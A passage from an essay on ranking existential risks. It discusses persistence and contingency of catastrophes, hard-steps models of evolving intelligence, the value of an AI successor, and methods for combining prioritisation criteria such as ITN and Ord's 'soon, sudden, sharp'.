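A fall in the risk to 1 percent would be a remarkable achievement, but its value would be far below the astronomical values that people associate with existential risk. For values that large, the risk would have to fall much lower, and soon. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, what comes after it makes almost no difference, because humanity probably won't survive that long.

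Advocates of the time of perils have suggested several ways the risk could fall. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a nuclear war on Earth, but perhaps not from a hostile AI that could follow people there. Wiser institutions might reduce every risk, although nobody has shown that they could bring the total down to 1 in 10,000 per century and keep it there.

Advanced AI offers the quickest way out of the time of perils. MacAskill expects it to predict disasters, help leaders avoid mistakes and end technological change once there is little left to discover. The same features could let a regime last for millions of years, so anyone who relies on AI to end the perils has to take lock-in seriously. If they dismiss lock-in because history never stops producing upheavals, they have a reason to expect that the perils won't stop either, and so to accept Thorstad's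 small numbers.

If AI could end the time of perils, it should rank higher than its share of this century's risk suggests. Preventing a nuclear war would save a future that is still dangerous, whereas making AI safe might remove a large risk and also reduce later ones.

### Events that cancel an effect

Thorstad's model covers only survival. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a more general model that can also cover a reform or a dictatorship. He imagines someone who tries to put the world into a better state than it would otherwise be in. Later events may cancel the difference, and from then on the effort no longer matters. For example, a second disaster might destroy the civilisation that the effort saved, or another intelligent species might have evolved if humanity had died out.

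If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The difference then lasts 1 ÷ r years on average, which is 1,000 years at a rate of 0.1 percent a year and a million years at 0.0001 percent. If the better state is worth v more per year than the alternative, the expected value of bringing it about is v ÷ r.

The outcomes above can be compared by their rate of cancellation. An ordinary dictatorship has a high rate, since coups, deaths and revolts can all end it. A collapsed civilisation might have a lower one, because rebuilding takes centuries. A regime protected by AGI could have one of the lowest, if Finnveden and his co-authors are right. A risk deserves extra weight for persistence only to the extent that its end state is hard to cancel. The evidence on this is much weaker than the evidence on how many people would die at the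 start.

Uncertainty about the rate tends to lengthen the expected duration. If annual rates of 0.1 and 0.0001 percent are equally likely, the expected duration is the average of 1,000 and 1,000,000 years, which is 500,500. An assessor who averaged the two rates first would get about 2,000 years, which is far too low. Doubts about lock-in therefore reduce its importance less than they seem to, unless the doubter is almost certain that the higher rate is correct. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of the lower rate doubles the expected duration from 1,000 years to about 2,000.

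Tarsney found that the case for trying to influence the far future holds up well for people willing to maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Someone unwilling to base a budget on a 1 in 1,000 chance can reasonably give less weight to how long the damage would last, and will then care more about how many people a catastrophe would harm in the first few generations.

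## Whether the outcome would have come about anyway

A catastrophe can have permanent effects and still make little difference if something similar would have happened without it. MacAskill calls this low contingency. People who say an outcome "would have come about anyway" may mean any of three things, each of which affects a different part of an estimate: that another disaster would have struck, that something as valuable would have replaced humanity, or that other people would have prevented the catastrophe.

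### Other disasters, replacements and rescuers

Suppose police stop a group from releasing a deadly virus, but another group would release the same virus five years later. The police have gained five years, which matter a great deal if people use them to develop a vaccine and much less if they don't. OpenAI's "net new" test addressed whether an outcome would have come about anyway, but for a single AI capability.

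The possibility of another disaster usually reduces the value of eliminating a whole category of risk only slightly. If nuclear war and pandemics each have an independent 10 percent chance of ending civilisation this century, the total risk is 19 percent. Eliminating one of them cuts the total to 10 percent, a drop of 9 points instead of 10. The one-point difference is the chance that both would have struck. If each risk were 50 percent, eliminating one would cut the total by only 25 points, from 75 to 50 percent. The possibility of another disaster therefore matters most to people who are very pessimistic.

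A replacement for humanity reduces what is lost when humanity dies out:

loss = value of humanity's future × (1 − chance of a replacement × its value relative to humanity's)

If there is a 50 percent chance that another civilisation would arise after human extinction, and its future would be 60 percent as good as humanity's, the expected loss from extinction is 70 percent of the usual estimate. This correction applies to the importance of extinction risk.

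Neglectedness already accounts for the possibility that someone else would prevent the catastrophe. In *Supplement*, a companion to his *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill (2026) expects others to do a good deal to prevent extinction because most people don't want to die. American regulators assume that people would pay about $10 million for each death avoided. At that price, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that everyone in the United States dies is worth over $1 trillion. MacAskill doesn't expect the country to spend that much, but he thinks clearer evidence of danger would turn some of this willingness to pay into action. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs and that it may be of little use for judging extinction risk.

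An assessor should count a forecast of other people's work only once. With logarithmic returns, if others will do ten times as much work as first assumed, an extra unit of work is worth a tenth as much. Dividing by ten again because "others will probably solve it anyway" would count the same work twice and cut the value to a hundredth.

### Would another technological species evolve?

If a pandemic killed every human but no other animals, another species might eventually build a civilisation. The main reason to doubt this is a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the brightening sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in roughly another billion. The speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star depend on unrelated processes, so there is no obvious reason for the time humans took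 to appear to be so close to the total time available.

Carter's explanation was that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has available. Most planets run out of time, and on the few where intelligence evolves, it tends to appear late. He attributed the delay to a few hard steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. In his model, the time left after the last step is roughly the habitable period divided by one more than the number of hard steps. With four steps and a habitable period of 5.2 billion years, that gives 1.04 billion years, close to current forecasts of the time left.

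Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimated this statistically in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They assumed that the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence each have a constant chance of happening per unit of time, and that even the order of magnitude of that chance is unknown. They then corrected for the fact that only planets where every transition happened have anyone to study them. In versions with three or four transitions, they found a probability of about 99 percent that the rates would give a planet like Earth less than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time.

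This result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Fossils can rule out very fast rates but can't distinguish slow ones from extremely slow ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed average waits of up to 10 billion billion years. In one version with three transitions, they would have had to lower that limit to about 40 billion years to put even a tenth of the probability on rates that give Earth a better than 10 percent chance. They think a limit that low would be unrealistic.

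The estimate also covers the whole chain of steps leading to intelligence, whereas a species that replaced humans would have to repeat only the last part. Suppose three earlier steps each had a 1 percent chance of success and the step to intelligence had a 30 percent chance. The chance of completing all four would be 3 in 10 million. But after a pandemic that killed only humans, the chance of a replacement would still be 30 percent, because complex cells, sex and large-brained animals would already exist. Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare in the universe and still be likely to return on Earth.

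*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. On this account, humans arrived late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 percent. The atmosphere reliably reached such levels only about 400 million years ago, so no species like ours could have lived here for the first 91 percent of the planet's history.

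They also question whether a step that happened only once must be improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving evidence, or the first species to succeed may have kept others from following. Crows use tools, and octopuses solve problems although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a simple worm. Several kinds of early human may have been developing similar abilities before our species took over the niche. If humans are keeping other species from becoming technological, human extinction would remove that obstacle.

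That explanation works only for the period since humans appeared. Vertebrates had lived on land for more than 300 million years before that, with enough oxygen and no technological species to stop them, and as far as anyone knows none built a civilisation. Mills and colleagues point out that traces of a very old civilisation might be hard to recognise. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they suggest testing the alternatives by looking for signs of oxygen and technology on planets around other stars.

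Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already accounted for oxygen in a version of their model that made land vertebrates impossible until oxygen was plentiful, and intelligence impossible until there were land vertebrates. Fast rates became more plausible, but over 60 percent of the probability still fell on rates that give intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance. A late start explains why people didn't appear earlier, but it doesn't show that they were likely to appear once they could.

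A wide range of chances remains possible for another technological species replacing humanity. Humanity's own history is consistent with such a species taking an average of either 400 million or 10 billion years to evolve once there is enough oxygen. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance of a replacement is 1 − e^(−2.5), or 92 percent, with the first average and about 10 percent with the second.

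Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, give a reason to lean towards the lower figure. They think the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. A symbolic language needs signs, minds able to interpret them and feedback that keeps the two matched. These depend on one another, so they have to develop together. A replacement species would inherit the genetic code but would have to invent language again. This is a conjecture, though, and they don't estimate how long that step takes. MacAskill, by contrast, thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop civilisation if only humans died out.

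If two events are equally likely to end humanity, the one that also destroys other species is worse by this measure. A virus that infects only humans would leave chimpanzees alive, while a severe nuclear winter might kill many large animals, and mirror bacteria might kill far more. Aliens might also settle this part of the universe if humanity died out, which MacAskill considers about as likely as not. That possibility reduces the loss from human extinction by the same proportion whether the cause is a pandemic or a war, so it doesn't change their order.

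### What an AI successor would be worth

After an AI takeover, humanity's replacement would already be here. The AI systems would probably stop any other species from building a rival civilisation, so how much humanity had lost would depend on what they valued and did.

Some people think a good future has to be recognisably human, so a world run by AI might seem empty to them even if the AI reflected carefully on morality. Others, including the writer Dan Faggella, hope for a "worthy successor" and expect the best futures to involve beings very unlike us. MacAskill takes a position between these, arguing that from many moral perspectives a future under misaligned AI is very unlikely to have exactly zero value. He suggests that developers choose the values they try to give AI partly so that the future would still go well if humans lost control.

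An AI future could also be worse than nothing. It might contain a great deal of suffering, or the AI might spread worthless structures through space and crowd out aliens who would have used the resources well.

The table applies these views to Ord's 2020 figures of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. It assumes that an existential pandemic would kill all humans and no other species, and that a new technological species would then have a 60 percent chance of evolving. A value of 1 means as good as humanity's own future.

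| View | Value of the AI's future | Value of a new species' future | Expected loss from AI compared with pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a human future matters | 0 | 0 | 3 times |
| Other species matter, but this AI's future is worthless | 0 | 1 | 7.5 times |
| The AI's future is half as good as ours | 0.5 | 1 | 3.75 times |
| The AI is nearly an equal successor | 0.9 | 1 | 0.75 times |
| The AI's future does harm | −0.5 | 1 | 11.25 times |

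AI still ranks above pandemics on most of these views. It ranks below them only if the AI's future would be worth more than about 87 percent of humanity's. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of a successor as valuable as humanity and an 80 percent chance of a worthless one should value the AI's future at an average of 20 percent of humanity's, which makes the loss from AI six times the loss from pandemics. The possibility of a good successor therefore does little to lower AI's rank unless it is very probable.

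The table leaves out the people alive at the time. A successor would not make up for their deaths, so these differences hardly matter to anyone who gives those deaths most of the weight.

### Surviving and Flourishing

If humanity survives, people still have to choose what to do with the future, and they might choose well or badly whatever anyone does now. MacAskill's model divides the expected value of the future into two factors:

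value of the future ≈ Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, if that loss doesn't happen. A loss is near-total if it leaves the future's value within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so an AI takeover with a moderately good result counts as surviving. MacAskill admits this can be unintuitive.

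Suppose Surviving is 90 percent and Flourishing is 30 percent. The value of the future is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Raising Surviving by one percentage point gives 0.91 × 0.3 = 0.273, a gain of 0.003. Raising Flourishing by one point gives 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.279, a gain of 0.009, three times as large. A point adds more value when it goes to the lower factor. On the estimates MacAskill considers reasonable, a point of Flourishing is worth between 1.3 and 99 points of Surviving.

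He adds that preventing a catastrophe may save a worse future than the average. For example, the world might be equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and Flourishing at 1 percent. Average Flourishing is then 10 percent. But 95 percent of preventable catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so preventing one saves a future with an average Flourishing of only 1.9 percent. That is worth about a fifth of what the simple model implies.

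MacAskill guesses that problems of Flourishing are about 100 times as large in scale as problems of Surviving, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, so his guesses, taken literally, make work on Flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on Surviving. He claims only that the two are at least comparable in value. This caution makes sense, because he expects that if his case fails, it will fail on tractability. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but governments would have to agree on rules for settling space or for the rights of AI systems.

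### Would people find good values without help?

If people who survive will work out what is good and pursue it, as they have gradually come to condemn slavery, flourishing will be high anyway and efforts to raise it will change little. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) agree in *No Easy Eutopia* that there would be more to gain from ensuring survival if survival made a near-best future very likely. They deny that it does, because they think only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value.

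One argument in the series treats value as a product of several factors, so a single serious failing can ruin an otherwise excellent future. If there are five factors and a society achieves 60 percent on each, it gets about 8 percent (0.6^5) of the possible value. If the factors were averaged, it would get 60 percent. Much of the disagreement about Flourishing is therefore about how different kinds of value combine, which historical evidence cannot settle.

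An outcome can be likely even if few possible futures contain it, provided people try to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless conclude that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people will have to try hard to reach it. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because a bad aeroplane crashes and its designers soon find out, whereas a society that mistreats animals or digital minds may prosper for centuries without noticing its mistake.

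Even without certainty, a good chance that people would converge on a near-best future unaided would greatly reduce the value of increasing Flourishing relative to Surviving. If that chance is 70 percent, and people would otherwise get 10 percent of such a future's value, Flourishing is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73 percent. With Surviving at 80 percent, raising Flourishing by one percentage point is then worth about as much as raising Surviving by 1.1 points. If there is no chance of convergence, it is worth as much as raising Surviving by eight points.

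In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which people survive. One participant objected that extinction lasts forever, while improvements to values and institutions are likely to fade. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, and that present choices could affect what people lock in later. The participant's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. Another suggested that preventing extinction would attract a broader coalition, making it more tractable but less neglected. A more cynical commenter called attempts to change humanity's path long-term power grabs by people with particular values. If that is right, such attempts will meet resistance once others notice them, and MacAskill himself expects active opposition where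 a better future would require people alive today to give something up.

### Is dangerous technology inevitable?

The common argument that it's pointless to hold back from building a dangerous technology, because someone else will build it, is stronger when more groups could do so. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 2 percent chance per year of creating a dangerous pathogen. With ten laboratories, the average wait for the first success is about 5.5 years, and it rises only to about 6 if one gives up. With two, the average wait is about 25 years, and it doubles to 50 if one gives up. An agreement among all ten laboratories could still matter a great deal, even though one withdrawal makes little difference.

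Past restraint has had mixed results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them, although many more could have built them. Bomb materials are hard to make, inspectors can look for them, and some countries rely on an ally's weapons. By contrast, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

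Scientists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The pause gave them time to prepare, and the work then resumed. Scientists have come closer to giving up human cloning altogether. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and there is still no credible evidence of a cloned human baby. But few people want one, so a ban is easy to keep. A consensus can be fragile. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite wide agreement that nobody should try.

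These cases probably make technology look more inevitable than it is, because people rarely hear about weapons that nobody pursued. But they suggest that restraint lasts longest when a technology is expensive, easy to detect or not very useful. Engineered pathogens are cheap and easy to hide, but few people have a reason to release one. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, and it needs large data centres, which should make an agreement easier to check. But it could also bring enormous profits and military power, so the temptation to break an agreement is much greater than it was for cloning. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies can stop for weeks, but they are weak evidence that companies, or the governments that depend on them, would stop for decades.

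A catastrophe may be avoidable even if the technology that could cause it is inevitable. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive whatever anyone does. If it arrives in five years, there is a 60 percent chance that people can control it, and if it arrives in ten, a 75 percent chance. Delaying it from year five to year ten then raises the chance of a good outcome by 15 percentage points. Someone who scored the delay only by how long it held back the technology would count five years and miss almost all of the delay's value.

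## Whether the criteria can be combined into one ranking

A funder who judges each risk by its date, speed, warnings, persistence and contingency may find that these criteria favour different risks, but still has only one budget to divide. For example, nuclear war would leave very little time to respond, while an AI takeover might do damage that lasts far longer. Some people think these criteria don't need to be combined, because a good estimate of importance, tractability and neglectedness already takes all of them into account.

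### Why three factors may be enough

Multiplying the three factors together gives the good done per extra dollar. One answer in *Factors other than ITN?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore calls the quantitative framework exhaustive by definition. Suppose an assessor estimates that an extra million dollars would do equal good on two risks, and then learns that one of them is more sudden. If suddenness affects how much good the money does, the assessor should correct the estimate, and adding suddenness as a fourth factor would then count it twice. If it doesn't, a donor who wants to do the most good has no reason to consider it.

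This deflationary view doesn't depend on the usual three factors. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* drops neglectedness from the main formula and defines tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. MacAskill and colleagues sketch another division, which multiplies the average progress per unit of work by "leverage", meaning how much easier progress is now than on average. If solving a problem would take 1,000 units of work, the average unit solves 0.1 percent of it. If the next unit would solve 0.3 percent, leverage is 3. The next unit solves the same 0.3 percent however many factors someone uses to calculate it.

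If the deflationary view is right, each further criterion should have a place inside the three factors.

| Criterion | Where it belongs | What the assessor should estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Importance | How long the damage would last |
| Contingency | Importance | How much of the damage would have happened anyway |
| Soon | Future neglectedness | How much work other people will do before the risk strikes |
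| Sudden | Probability (part of importance) and tractability | How likely a response is to fail, and how much good late work can do |
| Sharp | Future neglectedness | How much extra work a smaller disaster would prompt |

MacAskill and colleagues place persistence and contingency inside importance. The other three placements follow from the reasons Ord and Cotton-Barratt give for caring about timing.

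An invented example shows the appeal of this approach. Two risks each have a 2 percent chance of beginning. The first is sudden, so a response would fail 90 percent of the time, and it gives no warning, so other people will have done only 10 units of work on it. The second is slower, so a response would fail 45 percent of the time, and a smaller disaster beforehand will raise the total work to 28 units. The chances of catastrophe are therefore 1.8 and 0.9 percent. If the losses are equal and returns to work are logarithmic, an extra unit of work is worth 2 × 2.8 = 5.6 times as much on the first risk.

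Suddenness contributes the factor of 2 and sharpness the factor of 2.8. These weights come from the estimates, so nobody has to decide how much either criterion matters. Persistence works the same way. If the second risk would do the same yearly damage for ten times as long, the advantage of the first falls to 5.6 ÷ 10 = 0.56, and the second deserves the extra work.

People who like this approach still disagree about where some criteria belong. In *Urgency in the ITN framework*, another forum discussion, one commenter counts urgency as part of importance. Another counts it as part of tractability, because stopping a new industry such as octopus farming may be far easier now than in five or ten years, once it is established. A third, whom *How to factor urgency when comparing problems?* identifies as MichaelStJules, includes it in a version of neglectedness that counts the resources people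 will spend in future. The last two answers are compatible, because a problem may become harder to solve and also attract more help. An assessor who considers only one of these changes will misjudge the problem's urgency.

### Why people might still need a longer list

The deflationary view applies to perfect estimates, which real assessors rarely make. The forum answer that calls the framework exhaustive also lists things people often miss. They may measure importance only in years of healthy life and ignore effects on economic growth or existential risk. They may forget that solving one problem frees money for other problems, or that a project can be worth funding for what it teaches them. They may also report their first estimate without allowing for the chance that an unusually promising result is partly luck.

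Assessors can also easily overlook timing, because this year's spending is the easiest figure to look up. The formula uses spending over the next twenty years, and asking whether the risk is likely to give warning makes assessors think about that period. So the criteria can be useful even if they contain no new kind of value.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts most of the deflationary view, since they treat the further criteria as reminders instead of extra factors. But a critic of the longer list then has to show more than that persistence belongs inside importance. If most people who estimate importance leave persistence out, the longer list might still improve their estimates, and researchers could test whether it does.

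### Ord's missing rule

In 2022 four critics identified five frameworks in chapter 6 of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*: ITN, the layers of defence against extinction, correlations between risks, risk and security factors, and "soon, sudden, sharp". They thought all five were reasonable, but complained that Ord gives no rule for combining them. As far as they could tell, he hadn't combined them to produce his own ranking either.

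The critics imagine one person who puts AI first because it has the highest probability and is sharp, and another who puts nuclear war first because it is sooner and is also a serious risk factor. Both can cite criteria from the same chapter, but the chapter doesn't say whose criteria should count for more. The critics feared that people would choose whichever weights supported what they already believed, either deliberately, as a nuclear industry lobbyist might, or without noticing, as an honest researcher might.

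They considered the defence that Ord's use of several frameworks without fixed weights might encourage people to discuss and investigate the risks, but they thought the confusion caused by the variety outweighed this benefit. They also mentioned model averaging, in which an assessor ranks the risks with several models and averages the results, but they had not studied it in depth. Averaging wouldn't remove the difficulty, because someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each model.

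Placing the criteria inside the three factors does more to settle the dispute. Ord put the risk from AI at 10 percentage points, about 17 times the 0.6 points that nuclear war contributed in the earlier example once its effect on later risks was included. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the next dollar should go to nuclear war only if the work done on AI before that risk strikes will be more than 17 times the work done on nuclear war before it strikes. The two people may still disagree, but about budgets and dates rather than how much they care about soonness.

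Tractability could change the answer. The critics objected that Ord hardly estimates it, although scientists understand biological threats much better than they understand how AI might cause a catastrophe. If AI is ten times less tractable than nuclear war, which is about as large a difference as Cotton-Barratt usually expected, the threshold falls from 17 to 1.7. Leaving out a standard factor may therefore distort a ranking more than leaving out a new criterion.

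### Two sets of weights

Ord doesn't give scores for his timing criteria, so the ratings below are invented. They run from 1 to 5, with a higher number meaning a stronger reason to prioritize the risk. The weights apply to soon, sudden, sharp and persistent, in that order.

| Risk | Soon | Sudden | Sharp | Persistent | Total with weights 3, 3, 1, 1 | Total with weights 1, 1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
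| Nuclear war | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 33 | 19 |
| Pandemics | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 27 | 25 |
| AI | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 34 |

Nuclear war scores 3 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 33 with the first set of weights and ranks first. It ranks last with the second set, although the ratings are the same. Someone who had seen the ratings could pick weights that gave their preferred answer and then call the result objective.

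However, changing the weights can't produce every possible order. AI scores at least as high as pandemics on every criterion and higher on two, so it ranks above pandemics whenever either of those two has any weight. Nuclear war and AI each lead on two criteria, so their order depends on the weights. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* describes the same limit in the informal version of ITN, which can't rank two areas when each leads on a different factor.

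With equal weights, AI ranks first in the table with a total of 16, against 13 for each of the other two risks. If soon and sudden share one weight, and sharp and persistent share another, nuclear war ranks above AI only when the first weight is more than twice the second. An assessor can publish this threshold with the ranking so that readers can see which judgement the result depends on.

### Counting one fact twice

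Adding criteria also makes it easier to count the same feature in a risk's favor more than once. In the earlier example of two risks 10 and 40 years away, an extra unit of work was worth four times as much on the nearer one.

If an assessor measures neglectedness by all the work people will do before each risk strikes, that measure already includes this factor of four. Multiplying by four again because one risk is nearer would wrongly raise that risk's advantage to 16.

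But another assessor might measure neglectedness by this year's work, which is equal for the two risks, and would then need to multiply by four once to account for the date. The same adjustment would be a mistake for the first assessor, so readers can't tell whether it is correct without knowing how each assessor measured neglectedness.

The standard three factors have this problem too. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, Robert Wiblin argued in 2016 that vague boundaries between the factors lead people to count things twice. A neglected problem may stay important because nobody has reduced it, and tractable because nobody has tried the easiest solutions. If it then scores highly on all three factors, that is mostly because few people work on it.

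One way to avoid this is to judge each factor while holding the others fixed. An assessor can ask how important a problem would be if nobody were working on it, and how easy it would be to solve compared with other equally neglected problems. The assessor has to ask the same questions about every problem. Otherwise, a large existing workforce may lower one problem's importance score but not another's.

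### Adding, multiplying, screening and checking

Weighted scores are easy to explain and don't require anyone to measure persistence in the same units as speed. Some evidence also supports them. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies in which people predicted outcomes such as students' grades, and found that simple sums with equal weights often did better than expert judgement. But researchers in those studies knew which factors were relevant and could check the results, whereas nobody can check a ranking of existential risks against past extinctions.

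In a 1976 book on multi-criteria decisions, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions under which scores for different criteria can be added. Roughly, the value of doing better on one criterion must not depend on the scores for the others. Global risks clearly don't meet this condition, so adding their scores can be misleading. Whether the damage would be permanent matters a great deal if a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, but hardly at all if the chance is one in a trillion.

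People also can't interpret a weight until they know what range its scale covers. Weighting persistence three times as heavily as soonness could be sensible if a persistence rating of 1 means ten years of damage and a 5 means extinction, but it would be very odd if a 5 meant only twenty years. The weight should reflect how much the difference between the lowest and highest ratings matters, not how important persistence seems in general.

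Multiplication solves some of these problems if the assessor multiplies real quantities, as in the ITN formula, but not if the assessor multiplies ratings from 1 to 5. If the first set of weights from the example is used as powers, soon and sudden each count three times in the product. Nuclear war then scores 5³ × 5³ × 1 × 2 = 31,250 and AI scores 4³ × 3³ × 4 × 5 = 34,560. This puts AI first, although addition with the same ratings and weights put nuclear war first. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, nuclear war would score zero because its sharpness rating of 1 would become 0, while the gaps between weighted sums would stay the same.

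Ratings also hide very large differences. Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, but a scale from 1 to 5 can show a ratio of five at most. This is a familiar fault of risk matrices, the coloured grids in which companies rate probability against damage. Suppose a matrix calls any probability below 50 percent low and any loss below $50 million low. It would rate a 10 percent chance of losing $65 million as medium, because the loss is high, and a 35 percent chance of losing $40 million as low, because both the probability and the loss are low. But the expected losses are $6.5 million and $14 million, so the matrix ranks the smaller expected loss higher.

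The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when the most damaging events tend to be the least likely, as is usually the case with existential risks. Finer scales help, particularly logarithmic ones on which each extra point means ten times as much. Adding points on such scales is the same as multiplying the quantities they measure. This rules out arbitrary weights, because giving probability a weight of 3 would mean cubing it.

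Even when the multiplication is correct, one enormous number can determine the ranking. A danger with a one in a billion chance of destroying a trillion years of civilisation has an expected loss of 1,000 years. One with a 1 percent chance of destroying 10,000 years has an expected loss of 100. Many people would be reluctant to give the first danger ten times the priority, especially if someone had made up its probability. Cremer and Kemp (2024) suggest a simple plausibility threshold in *Democratising Risk*, which would keep highly improbable or fictional events from taking up researchers' attention.

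Such a screen can be useful when an estimate below the threshold would be little better than a guess. But screening on several criteria brings back the problem of choosing weights in another form, as with the company tests that can exclude a slow but severe harm. In the invented example, requiring a score of at least 3 on every criterion would leave only AI, while requiring it only on "soon" and "sudden" would keep all three risks without ranking them.

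The remaining option is to use the criteria as a checklist. The assessor estimates the three factors, then checks whether the estimates account for the risk's date, speed, warnings, persistence and contingency. If one of these is missing, the assessor corrects the relevant estimate instead of scoring each criterion separately. The forum answer recommends something similar, with a direct ITN estimate followed by a separate one that accounts for everything else. Keeping both lets other people see how much the corrections changed the result.

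A checklist works only if people use it seriously. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall after hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists, which the province had encouraged by requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use. Someone assessing global risks could also complete a checklist without changing any numbers, or keep making corrections until the risk they favoured ranked first. Recording each correction and its reason before calculating the final ranking would make this harder.

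Ord's four critics suggested avoiding part of the ranking problem by making humanity more resilient. Stores of food, medicine and technical knowledge could help survivors of many disasters, including unforeseen ones. But they also wanted to fund work on specific risks once resilience had reached an acceptable level, and they did not specify that level. Food stores would be much less useful against an AI that hunted down survivors than in a nuclear winter, so deciding how much to spend on them still requires some view of which disasters are likely.

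### Who should choose the criteria

An estimate of good done per dollar depends on what people count as good. Another answer in the forum discussion points out that ITN is exhaustive only if "good done" includes everything someone values for its own sake, such as equality. ITN also leaves out objections to the means, unless the assessor counts only progress that people can make without lying or blackmail. Two people could therefore agree on every prediction about nuclear war and AI and still rank the two risks differently.

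Cremer and Kemp think the definitions used in the study of existential risk have obscured such disagreements. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches a very advanced level of technology. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without much technological progress would therefore be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this. They also cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views on which actions are judged by their results.

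Their argument also applies to the further criteria. Giving persistence a high weight favours people who may live in the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would give it much less weight, and might rank a war that killed half of humanity above a slow loss of potential. Cremer and Kemp therefore want a wider range of people to help choose which risks are worth taking. They propose surveys, more diverse researchers, and citizens' assemblies to discuss the recommendations before a larger group of ordinary people approves them.

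Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers do more than explore ideas and leave decisions to governments, because the field already influences policy through advice to the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General. They also argue that diverse groups make better judgements, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page on how groups solve problems. That evidence is more relevant to predictions than to values, since there may be no correct answer about how much future people matter. The stronger reason for participation is that everyone will bear the risk.

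One reply is that citizens don't need to vote on the whole ranking. How fast a virus spreads and how much work people will do before it strikes are questions of fact, even if the answers are uncertain. If the deflationary mapping is right, soonness, suddenness and sharpness depend mostly on such facts, while values mainly affect importance. An assembly could decide how much weight future generations deserve, and specialists could estimate the rest. This division fits Cremer and Kemp's own wish to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of how bad they would be.

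Cremer and Kemp would probably accept only part of that reply. When there is little evidence, researchers' preferences can affect their predictions too. They suspect that AI ranks above climate change partly because people can tell a more complete story about how it would kill everyone. Outsiders might notice such assumptions when specialists share them. But better evidence is still the best remedy for a bad prediction, and a majority can be wrong about how long a regime would last.

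Wider participation also has limits. Future people can't attend an assembly, although a high weight on persistence is largely for their benefit. Majority votes may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose a third of citizens rank nuclear war first, pandemics second and AI third. Another third rank pandemics first, then AI, then nuclear war, and the rest rank AI first, then nuclear war, then pandemics. Two thirds put nuclear war above pandemics, two thirds put pandemics above AI, and two thirds put AI above nuclear war, so whichever risk is placed first, a majority would rank another above it.

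An assembly could avoid some of this trouble by discussing only the value judgements that affect the result. In the invented scoring example, AI ranks above pandemics on any weights the assembly is likely to choose, and nuclear war ranks above AI only if soon and sudden get more than twice the weight of sharp and persistent. If almost all members agreed on whether soon and sudden deserve that much weight, a funder could act on the result even if the members still disagreed about the exact weights.
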